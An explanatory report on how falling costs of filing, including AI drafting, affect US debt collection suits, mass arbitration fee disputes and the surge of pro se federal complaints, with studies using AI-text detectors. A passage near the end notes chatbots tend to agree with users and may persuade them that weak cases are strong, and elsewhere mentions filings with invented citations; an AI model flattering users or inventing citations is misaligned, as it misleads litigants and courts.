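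Defendants who respond do better. In a study of more than 165,000 Utah cases, 53% of defendants with lawyers won, compared with 19% of those without. People with a strong defence are more likely to find a lawyer, so lawyers don't explain the whole difference. Debt Collection Lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits* reports that defendants with lawyers were 91.1% less likely to default, but this is nearly true by definition, since a lawyer's first job is to file a response.

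When both sides come to a hearing, they usually settle, often on a payment plan. In Oregon, 72% of mediated cases ended in agreement, and only 16% of those agreements later led to a seizure of wages or bank funds. But just 1% of cases reached mediation, because the court offers it only after the defendant answers the suit.

Every state sets a time limit, between three and ten years, for suing over a debt, but in most states judges consider it only if the defendant raises it. A collector with an expired claim therefore wins against anyone who doesn't appear in court. The defendant has to disprove the debt, much as people who received Robodebt notices did.

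### What a higher response rate would cost a court

Judges don't normally test an undefended claim, so a default judgment takes very little of their time. Alexa Rosenbloom, who directs a consumer law clinic at Harvard, told GBH News that the decision-maker usually "just sort of rubber stamps it". Courts have therefore been able to handle millions of debt suits with roughly the same procedures they designed for cases where both sides have lawyers, but they would have trouble if defendants started to use those procedures.

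Take a court that receives 10,000 debt suits a year. Suppose a default judgment takes three minutes of a judge's time, and a case with a response takes thirty, averaged over those that settle quickly and those that need a full hearing. If 20% of defendants respond:

8,000 defaults × 3 minutes = 400 hours

2,000 answered cases × 30 minutes = 1,000 hours

total = 1,400 hours

If AI helps more people respond and the rate rises to 60%:

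4,000 defaults × 3 minutes = 200 hours

6,000 answered cases × 30 minutes = 3,000 hours

total = 3,200 hours

If a judge has about 1,400 hours a year to hear and decide cases, the court needs one judge in the first year and more than two in the second, even though the number of suits hasn't increased. For a court that starts at Oregon's 4%, the total rises almost fivefold, from 680 hours to 3,200.

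The minutes per case are assumptions, and the result depends on the ratio between them. If an answered case took only six minutes, the work would rise by a third, from 600 hours to 800. The 60% response rate is less speculative, since Utah's small claims courts may already reach it. Those courts can handle it because their hearings are short and most cases settle. The same rate would be much harder to handle in a court that requires written pleadings and a formal exchange of documents.

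Plaintiffs would also change their behaviour. The debt buyer with 1,000 debts made a profit of $90,000 when 800 people defaulted. If only 400 default and it still drops every answered case, it collects $120,000, spends $150,000 and loses $30,000. It could then offer less for the next bundle of debts, stop suing over the smallest debts, or send a lawyer to contest the answered cases. If it and its competitors halved their filings, the court would have 5,000 suits and 1,600 hours of work, only slightly more work than it had before.

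But AI can cut the buyer's costs too. If preparing and filing a suit costs $60 instead of $100, the buyer's spending falls to $110,000 and it makes $10,000 even when 60% of people respond. Filings continue, and the court has the full 3,200 hours of work. Defendants who respond and agree to pay would make the suits even more profitable. So a court's workload depends on whether the cost of answering a suit falls faster than the cost of filing one, and on how much of the remaining filing cost is a court fee that software can't reduce.

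Some of the extra hours would be useful, because the court would use them to check whether the plaintiff had sued the right person for the right amount, which it is supposed to do anyway.

### AI on the plaintiffs' side

A 2025 NCSC report suggested that AI was partly behind the rise in debt suits. Contract cases, which include debt, grew by 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, while other civil cases didn't rise in the same way under similar economic conditions. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so AI is a poor explanation for that year's growth. The end of pandemic relief explains it better, because banks and lenders had let many borrowers postpone payments, which left collectors with a backlog of unpaid debts to pursue.

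Diane Robinson, a researcher at the NCSC, told The Journalist's Resource, a research news site at Harvard, that courts can't tell whether AI wrote a competent complaint, and so can't count the ones it did. She said she would be surprised if law firms weren't using AI for first drafts of debt suits, which is an informed guess and probably a good one. But Hanna's staff already produced more than 1,000 suits a week without AI, so drafting can't have been much of an obstacle.

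AI may matter more in choosing whom to sue. In The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, explains that technology lets debt buyers analyse large batches of overdue accounts and profit from smaller balances. "Courts are choking on these cases," he says. This analysis includes ordinary statistics as well as AI. Debts that nobody would once have sued over become worth a filing fee, the same effect that cheaper suits had for patent plaintiffs.

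The other remaining cost for bulk filers is sending someone to court. Rosenbloom (2026), in *The Pervasive and Troubling Use of Coverage Attorneys in Assembly-Line Litigation*, points out that collection firms' own lawyers generally don't attend the hearings. The firms use stand-ins called "coverage attorneys". Hiring one is cheap, but still costs more than winning by default.

### AI on the defendants' side

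Answering a debt suit is a good task for a chatbot. The defendant has to admit or deny each numbered statement, raise defences such as an expired time limit, and ask the plaintiff for proof. The San Antonio Observer reports that Staci Dennett, a fitness entrepreneur, told ChatGPT to pretend to be a Harvard law professor, used it to refine her arguments in a debt case, and negotiated a settlement that saved her more than $2,000. SoloSuit, a company that sells help with answering debt suits, advertises that it has helped more than 364,000 people. It estimates that AI can do the first 80% of an answer, though it has a commercial interest in people needing help with the rest.

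Collectors have noticed the change. On an industry panel in July 2026, Brendan Little said 90% of the cases he sees from people without lawyers are AI-assisted (AR Daily Digest, 2026). But the panel was mostly about consumers who sue collectors for breaking debt collection and credit reporting laws. Those people have already decided to fight, so the figure is little evidence about the much larger group who never respond when a collector sues them.

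So far the court data show no sign of a surge in responses. The default rate in Massachusetts rose in 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that fewer than 4% of people sued over a debt have a lawyer. A free draft helps only defendants who know about the suit, understand that answering is worthwhile, and can pay or avoid the fee. Prompting people to respond may increase responses more than drafting answers for them. In a randomised trial in Boston, defendants who received letters from the court took part in their cases at twice the rate of those who received none. With or without AI, courts could greatly increase responses through better letters and automatic hearings if they had enough judges to handle the extra responses.

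### Proof before judgment

Another approach is to make the plaintiff prove the debt even when nobody contests it. Since 2009, North Carolina has barred its courts from entering a default judgment for a debt buyer without authenticated records that identify the original creditor, the account number and the amount, with an itemised list of charges. By 2018, eleven states had a rule of this kind. In 2026, Virginia and Washington passed laws that require documents such as a recent statement, the original contract or a record of who has owned the debt, and require courts to check them.

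These reforms have had mixed results. The Debt Collection Lab compared suits by debt buyers and other third-party collectors with suits by original creditors before and after several of the reforms. California's 2014 law reduced default judgments for at least a few years and delayed judgments by ten weeks. A Texas rule had no significant effect on filings, dismissals or the size of judgments. In a random sample of 88 suits that debt buyers filed in Connecticut in 2021 and 2022, none contained all the documents the state required, but the debt buyers still won most of them by default.

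The same group compared states before and after such reforms and found no evidence that credit card access or total card debt fell, though lenders might be expected to offer less credit when unpaid debts become harder to recover.

Time helps explain why courts fail to check the documents. If a proper check takes fifteen minutes, the 8,000 undefended cases in the imaginary court need 2,000 hours instead of 400. The extra 1,600 hours are almost as much work as the rise in responses from 20% to 60% would add. Absent defendants also don't complain when a court skips the check.

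AI could make the checking faster. The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with two Stanford research groups on a system that helps staff review debt claims. In preliminary tests, reviewers using it made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time than reviewers without it. That would cut the 2,000 hours to about 1,340, still more than three times what the court spends on defaults now. Ordinary software could handle some of the remaining work. For example, an electronic filing system could reject any request for a default judgment that lacks the required documents, so the plaintiff would have to supply them before a judge or clerk spent any time on the case.

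## Mass arbitration against companies that had barred class actions

In mass arbitration, thousands of customers or workers file claims against one company, which has to pay a fee for each claim before it can defend itself. When American companies wrote the contracts that allow this, hardly anyone filed claims. Lawyers began filing in bulk around 2018, using online advertising and automated forms, several years before generative AI was widely available.

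### Contracts that rule out class actions

Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit. An arbitrator hears the dispute instead of a judge, and the decision binds both sides with little chance of appeal. Many American companies require arbitration in the standard terms that customers and employees must accept. Those terms usually include a class action waiver, which requires each person to bring their claim alone.

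The waiver matters most for small claims, like those of the price-fixing victims in Landes and Posner's example. If a phone company overcharges a million customers by $30 each, a class action lets one lawyer pursue $30 million, but no customer acting alone will pay a lawyer to get $30 back.

In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that states could not refuse to enforce an arbitration clause on the ground that it barred class proceedings. The majority feared that companies facing one enormous combined claim would be "pressured into settling questionable claims". Justice Breyer, dissenting, asked what "rational lawyer would have signed on to represent the Concepcions" for a share of their $30.22 claim. In 2013 the court enforced a class waiver against merchants who had shown that proving their antitrust claims one by one would cost more than they could win. *Epic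 Systems v. Lewis* (2018) extended the rule to employees by five votes to four, despite a federal labour law that protects workers' right to act together.

In "Mass Arbitration" (2022), the law professor J. Maria Glover traces these rulings to a decades-long campaign by business groups against the class action. The article appears in the Center on Civil Justice's *Recent Developments in Arbitration*.

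### Fees that companies rarely had to pay

Companies agreed to pay most of the cost of arbitration. AT&T's clause in *Concepcion* required it to pay all the costs of any claim that wasn't frivolous. Other companies adopted the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers cases. In the best-known mass arbitration, those rules set filing fees of $300 for the worker and $1,900 for the company on each claim. Judges are more willing to enforce a clause that costs the claimant little, and the promise cost companies little because few people filed claims.

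About 826.5 million consumer arbitration clauses were in force in the United States in 2018, according to testimony that Glover cites. The two main providers, the AAA and JAMS, recorded 6,000 consumer arbitrations that year, or one for every 138,000 clauses. About one in 10,400 employees bound by arbitration clauses files a claim each year. At that rate, a company with 50,000 workers would expect five claims a year and a bill of less than $10,000.

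Another estimate in Glover's article suggests that employees have many more grievances than they take to arbitration. If they went to arbitration as often as they go to court, they would file between 320,000 and 727,000 claims a year, 60 to 140 times the actual number. Critics of such estimates reply that companies settle some disputes before anyone files, and that courts aren't a realistic option for most low-paid workers either.

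Business groups add that people who arbitrate fare well. *Private Power, Public Harm* (McTigue and Slawe, 2025), a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, puts the median consumer award in arbitration at more than three times the median in court. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had found that consumers won only about 20% of the arbitrations they brought and recovered 12 cents for each dollar they claimed. Neither set of figures covers people who never filed, and companies' budgets depended on many people not filing.

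### Five thousand claims at once

Filing in bulk required a cheap way to find claimants. In 2018 Teel Lidow founded FairShake, a website that lets consumers file arbitration claims through an automated system. It has since helped file tens of thousands of claims, according to *Concerted Arbitration* (2022), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum. In 2019 the law firm Keller Lenkner, now called Keller Postman, began filing claims for large numbers of app-based drivers and couriers.

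Law firms recruit these clients mainly through social media and targeted advertising. *Mass Arbitration* (2025), by Goodwin, a law firm that advises companies, describes advertisements that invite people to join with a few clicks and automated forms that produce the letter in which they hire the recruiting firm. Goodwin estimates that a recruiting firm can sign up 10,000 people in a week if it doesn't check them or their claims. Since everyone accepted the same contract and complains of the same conduct, the firm can send nearly identical demands in each client's name.

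At the fees above, 5,000 claims cost:

claimants' filing fees = 5,000 × $300 = $1,500,000

company's filing fees = 5,000 × $1,900 = $9,500,000

The company owes its share of the fees before any hearing and can't recover it by winning. Even if the company were certain that all 5,000 claims were worthless, it would save $2 million by settling them for $1,500 each, or $7.5 million in total. Fighting the claims would also mean paying arbitrators and lawyers. This is a nuisance settlement like those in patent suits, except that most of the pressure comes from fees the company agreed to in its contract.

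The claimants' law firm usually advances their fees, so it has to risk $1.5 million to start. That discourages a firm from filing claims it expects to abandon, though less than if the two sides paid equally. In 2019 Uber settled with almost 60,000 drivers for more than $146 million, or about $2,400 each.

### DoorDash's attempts to avoid its own clause

DoorDash, a food delivery company, required its couriers to accept arbitration under the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and to give up class actions. In August and September 2019, the law firm Keller Lenkner filed 6,250 individual demands for couriers who said DoorDash had wrongly treated them as independent contractors instead of employees. The couriers paid more than $1.2 million in fees, according to federal judge William Alsup's ruling in *Abernathy v. DoorDash* in the Northern District of California. The AAA asked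 DoorDash for nearly $12 million in fees. DoorDash's lawyers replied that the filings had "significant deficiencies" and that the company would not pay, and the AAA closed all 6,250 files.

DoorDash also changed its contract to replace the AAA with another arbitration body, the International Institute for Conflict Prevention & Resolution (CPR). In May 2019 DoorDash's law firm, Gibson Dunn, had approached CPR about the fees in mass filings. CPR sent the firm drafts of a new procedure for mass claims, and the firm returned them with comments and recommendations. CPR published the final version on 4 November. DoorDash then made couriers click through the new agreement before they could sign in for work. When the couriers sought an emergency order, DoorDash told Alsup that they could opt out and stay with the AAA.

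DoorDash also tried to avoid the arbitrations by settling a class action. Other couriers had filed it in a California state court in 2018, and the company had tried to get it dismissed because those couriers had agreed to arbitrate. DoorDash now asked Alsup to put the arbitration dispute on hold until the state court approved the settlement. Any courier who accepted the settlement would give up the claim they were trying to arbitrate. To opt out, each had to send an original ink signature, a requirement Alsup called an obvious attempt to make opting out as hard as possible.

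In February 2020 Alsup ordered DoorDash to start arbitration immediately with 5,010 couriers. Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash Got Its Arbitration Wish, Costing Millions Upfront* (2020) put the cost at nearly $10 million before any case was heard. Alsup refused to pause the proceedings or to keep the emails between CPR and Gibson Dunn secret. He wrote that employers had forced arbitration clauses and class action waivers on workers for decades, and he called it "hypocrisy" for DoorDash to now seek the class-wide lawsuit it had denied them.

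Alsup was wary of the claimants' lawyers too. He turned down the requests of 869 couriers, about 15% of the total, because their statements didn't show that they had accepted the clause. If Keller Lenkner turned out to have overstated its authority to act for the others, it would have to repay DoorDash's arbitration fees and legal costs.

Under a California law that took effect in January 2020, if a company hasn't paid its arbitration fees within 30 days of the deadline, the worker or consumer can take the claim to court, or insist on arbitration and have the company pay their legal fees. The law came too late for the DoorDash couriers. The state's supreme court has since upheld the law but weakened it. According to Law360's *Courts Weigh Arb. Fee Fights 1 Year After Top Calif. Ruling*, employers no longer lose the right to arbitrate if they pay late by accident, though they may have to show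 that the delay wasn't wilful or grossly negligent.

### Cheaper filing, batches and test cases

A company can avoid these fees by dropping its arbitration clause. Amazon did so in 2021 after receiving more than 75,000 arbitration demands, but its customers could then bring class actions. Most companies kept arbitration and looked for ways to handle claims in bulk.

The arbitration bodies AAA and JAMS changed their rules and fees in 2024 to reduce the burden of mass filings on companies, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Managing Mass Arbitration Risk* (2026) notes. The AAA's special rules apply once 25 similar consumer or employment claims are filed together. Each side pays a flat fee at the start. A "process arbitrator" then settles preliminary questions, such as whether the claimants met the filing requirements, and the parties pay individual case fees only for claims that get past this stage.

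The American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* (June 2026) lists a flat fee for claimants of $3,125 for any number of claims. For 5,000 claims, that is about 63 cents each, down from $300. If all 5,000 went forward, their filing fees would reach $400,000, at $125 each for the first 500 and $75 each for the rest. So the new schedule removed most of a company's reason to settle on the first day, but it also made it much cheaper for a law firm to file thousands of claims without knowing how good they are.

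Companies have also rewritten their arbitration clauses. Under batching, one arbitrator handles a group of similar claims for a single set of fees. If each batch held 100 claims, the 5,000 claims would need 50 fees of $1,900, or $95,000 instead of $9.5 million. Under staging, only some of the claims can go forward at a time, which saves fees but can cause extreme delay. At 50 claims every six months, the last of the 5,000 claimants would wait 50 years.

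Test cases, which lawyers call bellwethers, are meant to avoid the wait. The two sides pick a few typical claims, an arbitrator decides them, and the results guide a settlement of the rest. The results serve as a forecast as long as the other claimants can still insist on their own hearings. If the results bind them, they can lose cases in which they took no part. Courts have upheld some batching and staging clauses, but in 2024 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a clause that went much further.

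### Ticketmaster's rules in *Heckman v. Live Nation*

Live Nation, the concert promoter that owns Ticketmaster, expected many individual claims from ticket buyers who said it had used its market power to overcharge them. In June 2021 it became the first subscriber to New Era ADR, a new arbitration company that offered businesses protection against mass arbitration. New Era published its rules for mass claims the same day. Within two weeks Ticketmaster changed its terms so that anyone using its website agreed to those rules, even for tickets they had already bought. Customers often had to return to the site to use their tickets.

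The Ninth Circuit's *Heckman v. Live Nation Entm't* (2024) describes New Era's arbitration rules. When five or more cases raised common issues, New Era could group them under one arbitrator, whom it could replace at its own discretion. The claimants chose one test case, the company chose another, and the arbitrator decided how to pick a third. The decisions in these three cases became precedent for everyone else in the group, including people who filed later. Live Nation had the full record because it was a party to every test case. Hearings and awards were confidential, so the other claimants would learn of a decision only when Live Nation used it against them.

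Claimants had little chance to prove their claims in the test cases. They had no right to obtain documents from the company, could submit at most ten files of 25 pages each, and had about five pages for closing arguments. Live Nation's appeal brief, which dealt only with whether the clause was valid, was 82 pages long. The company could appeal an arbitrator's order to change its conduct, but a customer couldn't appeal if the arbitrator refused to issue one.

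The court held that the agreement was unconscionable under California law, meaning too unfair to enforce. The judges thought the rules gave the company most of the advantages of a class action but gave the other claimants almost none of its protections, such as notice and the right to opt out. They also found that *Concepcion* didn't protect Ticketmaster's waiver. Judge VanDyke, who agreed only with the result, reasoned that *Concepcion* concerned traditional arbitration between two parties and that Live Nation's scheme was a different kind of procedure.

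Lawyers who defend companies call the ruling narrow. The Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024) argues that it rests on New Era's unusual rules. Most of the opinion does, but the holding on *Concepcion* could apply to other companies in California whose clauses bind absent claimants to the results of test cases. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Live Nation's appeal in October 2025, as Claims Journal's *Live Nation Rejected by Supreme Court in Consumer Antitrust Case* (2025) reported.

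By then Ticketmaster had moved its arbitrations to JAMS and kept the class action waiver, according to TicketNews' *Supreme Court Rejects Live Nation Appeal Forcing It to Face Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025). In December 2025 the trial judge let the ticket buyers proceed as a class, Bloomberg Law's *Consumers Gain Class Certification in Suit Against Live Nation* (2025) reports, although the company's terms were meant to prevent class actions.

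### Mass claims and AI in 2026

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) received about 280,000 mass arbitration demands in 2024 and just under 105,000 in 2025. The number of campaigns barely changed, from 92 to 88, so the average campaign shrank from about 3,000 claims to 1,200. A few very large filings can account for most of a drop like this, and the AAA's figures leave out claims that companies settled before they were filed or that went to other bodies. The figures provide no evidence that AI has led to more claims.

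Goodwin's lawyers believe that generative AI is speeding up the recruitment of claimants, but they give no figures. Advertisements and automated forms had already made it very cheap to sign people up, but checking their claims is still expensive. Bracewell (2026), another law firm, reports that the new fee rules have made "fee bombing" less effective, and that claimants' firms are moving towards cases they can win on the merits, often with outside funding. AI could help check claims by reading claimants' account records, asking follow-up questions and rejecting people who were never customers. A careless firm could also use it to add convincing detail to unchecked claims. Schmitz (2026), in *Promise and Pitfalls of AI In Mass Arbitration*, argues that AI can make the process more efficient and accessible if lawyers use it under strict ethical rules.

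AI may also increase the number of cases that arbitrators can decide. The AAA has a tool that assesses the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it. Bloomberg Law's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the tool shortens cases from 60–75 days to 30–45, and that the AAA expects to extend it to consumer and employment disputes.

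If each of 5,000 claims takes an arbitrator four hours, the total is 20,000 hours, or more than 14 people working full time for a year at 1,400 hours each. If an arbitrator could check an AI-drafted decision in one hour, fewer than four people could do the work. Individual hearings for every claim would then be affordable, and a company that expected to win would have less reason to settle. But an arbitrator with thousands of similar drafts to approve might stop reading them closely, and the parties can rarely appeal.

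### Whether the settlements reflect the claims

Companies say that the fees make them settle regardless of the merits, and the fees are indeed the same for 5,000 invented claims as for 5,000 sound ones. McTigue and Slawe cite court papers about law firms that had apparently filed claims for children, dead people and people who had never dealt with the company. Some clients thought they were collecting money from a class settlement that didn't exist. Some agreements let the lawyers take up to 70% of what a client recovered. These examples don't show how common such practices are, and they come from lawyers who defend companies, writing for an organisation that campaigned for the clauses. They do show that a law firm can make money from claims it hasn't checked.

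McTigue and Slawe also describe firms that file claims in waves, threatening to file more unless the company settles all of them, including those not yet filed. This spreads out the firm's costs while the company's expected bill keeps growing. They concede that the new rules have eased some of the early pressure. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review in 2025 thought the fees still gave claimants' firms great leverage.

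Claimants argue first that the companies wrote the contracts and told the courts that individual arbitration was a fair substitute for a class action, so the companies should have to arbitrate when claimants file individually. Glover points out that a valid claim can be too small to pay for a lawyer, so the waivers had removed claims because of their size, not their merit. Glover objects to settlement pressure only when it comes from something other than the merits. *Concerted Arbitration* goes further and argues that federal labour law forbids employers to obstruct workers who arbitrate together, because *Epic Systems* took away only the right to a class action.

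The couriers had a right to file, and the fees would have put the same pressure on DoorDash if their claims had been bad. We could learn how often settlements follow the merits only if arbitrators decided a fair number of the claims, which they almost never do in consumer mass filings. Of the 6,360 such claims that the American Arbitration Association closed in 2025 after they had passed the preliminary stage, 72% settled and fewer than 1% ended in an arbitrator's decision, compared with about 14% of consumer cases outside mass filings. Nearly all the settlements came before the parties had appointed an arbitrator to hear the individual claim.

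Among the consumer cases that got that far, the share that settled rose from 59% in 2024 to 72% in 2025, whereas settlements should have become rarer after the fees changed if upfront fees were the only reason to settle. But one large campaign can move the rate, and parties may still settle to avoid the later fees, which the AAA lists as a possible reason. The share of these claims that claimants withdrew also rose, from 10% to 21%, which is consistent with law firms dropping weak claims after a closer look.

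Employment claims are worth more each. About 7% of those that closed in 2025 ended in a decision, close to the 9% for workers who arbitrate on their own. More than 32,000 claims from the transport industry reached the individual hearing stage that year. If 7% of them go to a decision, arbitrators will rule on more than 2,000. Those rulings would be much better evidence of how many such claims deserve to win.

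## AI-drafted lawsuits by people without lawyers

A mass arbitration needs a law firm to recruit claimants and advance their fees, but one person with a chatbot can draft and file a lawsuit without one. People who go to court without a lawyer are called pro se litigants. In the fields described so far, most of the automation was older than generative AI. For pro se lawsuits, generative AI itself may have lowered the cost, and the number filed in US federal courts has risen steeply since 2023.

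A federal complaint is hard for an untrained person to write. It must explain why the dispute belongs in federal court, identify the law the defendant broke, and give enough facts to make the claim plausible. If it fails on any of these, the judge can dismiss it before anyone looks at evidence. The filing fee is $405, about double the median in state courts. For roughly twenty years, only about 11% of federal civil cases involved a party without a lawyer.

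### Filings since 2022

For *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass claims over defective products. They matched these to 46 million entries from dockets, the courts' running lists of what is filed, ordered and scheduled in each case. They also ran 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI-written text.

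The share of cases in which at least one side had no lawyer rose from 11.4% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2023 to 14.5% a year later and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases averaged 23,210 a year until 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. Suits by plaintiffs without lawyers roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall, so most of the extra suits probably came from people who would not otherwise have sued. In all but six states, the 2025 total was higher than in any year before 2023.

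Vermont had the most extreme rise, from about 45 pro se cases a year to more than 1,100 in 2024. Immigrants filed nearly all the new cases, asking a judge to order the immigration service to decide delayed applications. Online groups had shared instructions for suing there because the court is small and quick. The person who wrote one widely read guide had asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot for a draft and then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Many of these people had a real grievance, and some had waited two years or more for a routine decision.

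The average number of docket entries in the first 180 days of a pro se case also rose, from 16.9 before 2023 to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. For cases with lawyers, it rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Courts still close pro se cases about as quickly as they did before the pandemic.

### Why the study doesn't prove that AI caused the rise

New York installed its speed cameras gradually, so researchers could compare streets that had them with streets that didn't. ChatGPT became available to the whole country on one day, which left Shah and Levy with no group of courts or litigants without it. They could only compare the years after its release with the years before. They do not claim to have identified a cause, but they find the pattern hard to explain unless AI played a part.

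Their best indirect evidence is the kind of case that increased. They reason that AI should matter most where drafting the complaint is most of the work. Suppose someone has a claim that would be worth $3,000 on average with a lawyer who charges $5,000, or $1,000 without one, after evenings of work that the person values at $1,500:

with a lawyer = $3,000 − $5,000 = −$2,000

alone = $1,000 − $1,500 = −$500

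alone, if AI cuts the work to $500 = $1,000 − $500 = $500

Because a chatbot can draft the complaint, a person without a lawyer may now file a lawsuit they would not otherwise have brought. A chatbot changes much less in a patent case, because the plaintiff still needs expert witnesses and months of exchanging documents, and the claim is worth little without them.

Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case by how often people had brought or defended them without a lawyer (pro se) before 2023. They call the half with the higher pro se shares simple and the other half complex. Simple cases include civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and complex cases include patents, insurance and product liability. The pro se share rose sharply in simple cases and barely changed in complex ones. Docket entries per pro se case rose from 16.4 to 24.3 in simple cases and from 19.0 to 19.2 in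 complex ones.

This fits the theory, but the way the cases were sorted makes it a weaker test. The simple types are by definition those where people already managed without lawyers, so anything that led more people to sue alone would probably show up there first. Shah and Levy partly answer this by comparing the two groups in another way. They class about 63% of the simple cases, and none of the complex ones, as new complaints that fit one of the federal courts' fill-in forms. The classification is their own, and the contrast is less clear than it looks because the courts also publish forms for Social Security appeals and unpaid wage claims, both in the complex group.

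Shah and Levy's random sample of 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, gives more direct evidence of AI use. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true 2026 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The sample also includes complaints by lawyers and probably overrepresents them, because it comes from a public archive that lawyers, journalists and researchers fill. The 18% therefore shows that AI text is entering federal complaints in general, but it doesn't measure how many pro se litigants use AI.

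### What AI detectors can and can't measure

Shah and Levy used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on a large collection of human and AI writing. Pangram almost never mistook one for the other, and it was the only detector that could keep false positives to one in 200 human texts without missing much AI text.

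AI-detection results were much less reassuring for legal documents from state courts, which handle more than 90% of American cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports that a single AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. Legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which gives a detector less to work with, and the companies that build detectors may not have trained them on it.

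To find better settings, the Stanford team needed documents they could be sure involved AI. They used nearly 1,000 court filings in which judges had found invented citations, along with a set of comparison filings. They then estimated how many new complaints looked more like the filings with invented citations than like those written before ChatGPT. By this method, the share of Santa Clara complaints drafted with AI, excluding debt collection cases, rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of those examined in 2026. Among people without lawyers, it rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of the complaints lawyers filed also showed signs of AI.

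The 72% figure is the best available estimate of how common AI drafting is among people who sue alone, but it covers only one wealthy county in Silicon Valley. The method also has a bias that is hard to measure, because people who file invented citations are the careless users, and those who rewrite a chatbot's draft may produce quite different text. The researchers describe their estimates as conservative.

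The Stanford result doesn't overturn Shah and Levy's. They flagged a complaint if Pangram gave any positive probability of AI, about the loosest setting possible, yet this flagged only one of 800 complaints written before ChatGPT was in wide use. False positives therefore can't explain the rise to 18%. The share of AI-drafted complaints that Pangram missed is unknown.

A detector that is good enough to estimate a trend can still be a poor basis for accusing one person. If it wrongly flags one in 200 human-written documents, a court that receives 40,000 human-written complaints and acts on every flag would accuse 200 innocent people. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports on writers who say that editors' detection tools flagged work they had written themselves.

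### Whether the new claims are weaker

If filing becomes easier, people should bring claims they would once have dropped, and those claims would probably be weaker on average. Shah and Levy found little change in the outcomes of pro se cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% before 2023 and 63% afterwards. The share that settled rose from 20% to 23%, and the share that pro se litigants lost outright fell from 19% to 13%. The share they won stayed under 1%.

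*The New Pro Se*, a study by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examined 2.8 million federal filings and the text of 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers in two broad categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. It scored complaints for signs of AI drafting based on how even their sentence lengths were, how varied their vocabulary was, and how much they used words that chatbots overuse. The share of freely written complaints with high scores was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before.

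Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% against 39.0%), even though the flagged complaints contained about a third more legal citations per thousand words. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4% of judgments and the others won 8.4%, but only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment, far too few to tell whether the rates differ.

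The two studies seem to disagree about the quality of AI-assisted claims, but they make different comparisons. Shah and Levy compare all pro se cases before and after ChatGPT, and Cohen-Sasson compares flagged with unflagged complaints after it. Of the resolved cases in the second study, 406 were flagged and 1,911 were not, so the flagged ones made up 17.5%. Their effect on the overall dismissal rate was small:

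dismissal rate for all = (0.175 × 61.1%) + (0.825 × 53.6%) = 54.9%

Without the flagged cases, the rate would have been 53.6%. A gap of 7.5 points in a sixth of the cases changes the overall rate by little more than one point, a difference Shah and Levy could hardly have noticed. Both findings can be true, because AI-assisted complaints may do somewhat worse while the average barely changes.

Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations for the gap. Chatbots supply citations and a formal tone, but federal judges mainly want specific facts that make the claim plausible, and only the plaintiff knows those. Easier drafting may attract weaker cases. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so they may persuade people that a poor case is a good one. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different remedies. If chatbots write badly about good claims, chatbots that write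 better will close the gap. If they encourage people with bad claims, better writing will only make those claims take longer to reject.

Both studies also leave out cases that are still open, which may include the stronger ones. Some of the complaints Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-drafted were surely written by people, since a few from before 2022 scored just as high. If the gap is real, this mislabeling would make it look narrower than it is.

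The Stanford researchers did not measure how the complaints fared. Dan Ho, one of them, told reporters that AI could improve complaints by people who previously had little access to legal knowledge, but could also produce arguments nobody should rely on, even when every case they cite is real.

For the people who sue, the number of successes matters as well as the rate. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals by a judge rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is between two and three additional dismissals for each additional settlement. Whether this is a net benefit depends on what the settlements were worth and what the dismissed cases cost defendants and courts, and nobody has measured either.

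Most of the newcomers are not habitual litigants. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, plaintiffs with no earlier complaint in the data filed 79.4% of the flagged complaints and 70.2% of the unflagged ones.

### Georgetown's objections

The most thorough criticism of Shah and Levy is Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, which accuses them of naming AI as the cause without evidence. The accusation is only partly fair, since they say they have not proved the cause but still call the rise "technology-driven" in their conclusion. Georgetown offers two other causes, hard times and a retreat by federal agencies. It also objects to the study's use of detectors and the way it describes people without lawyers.

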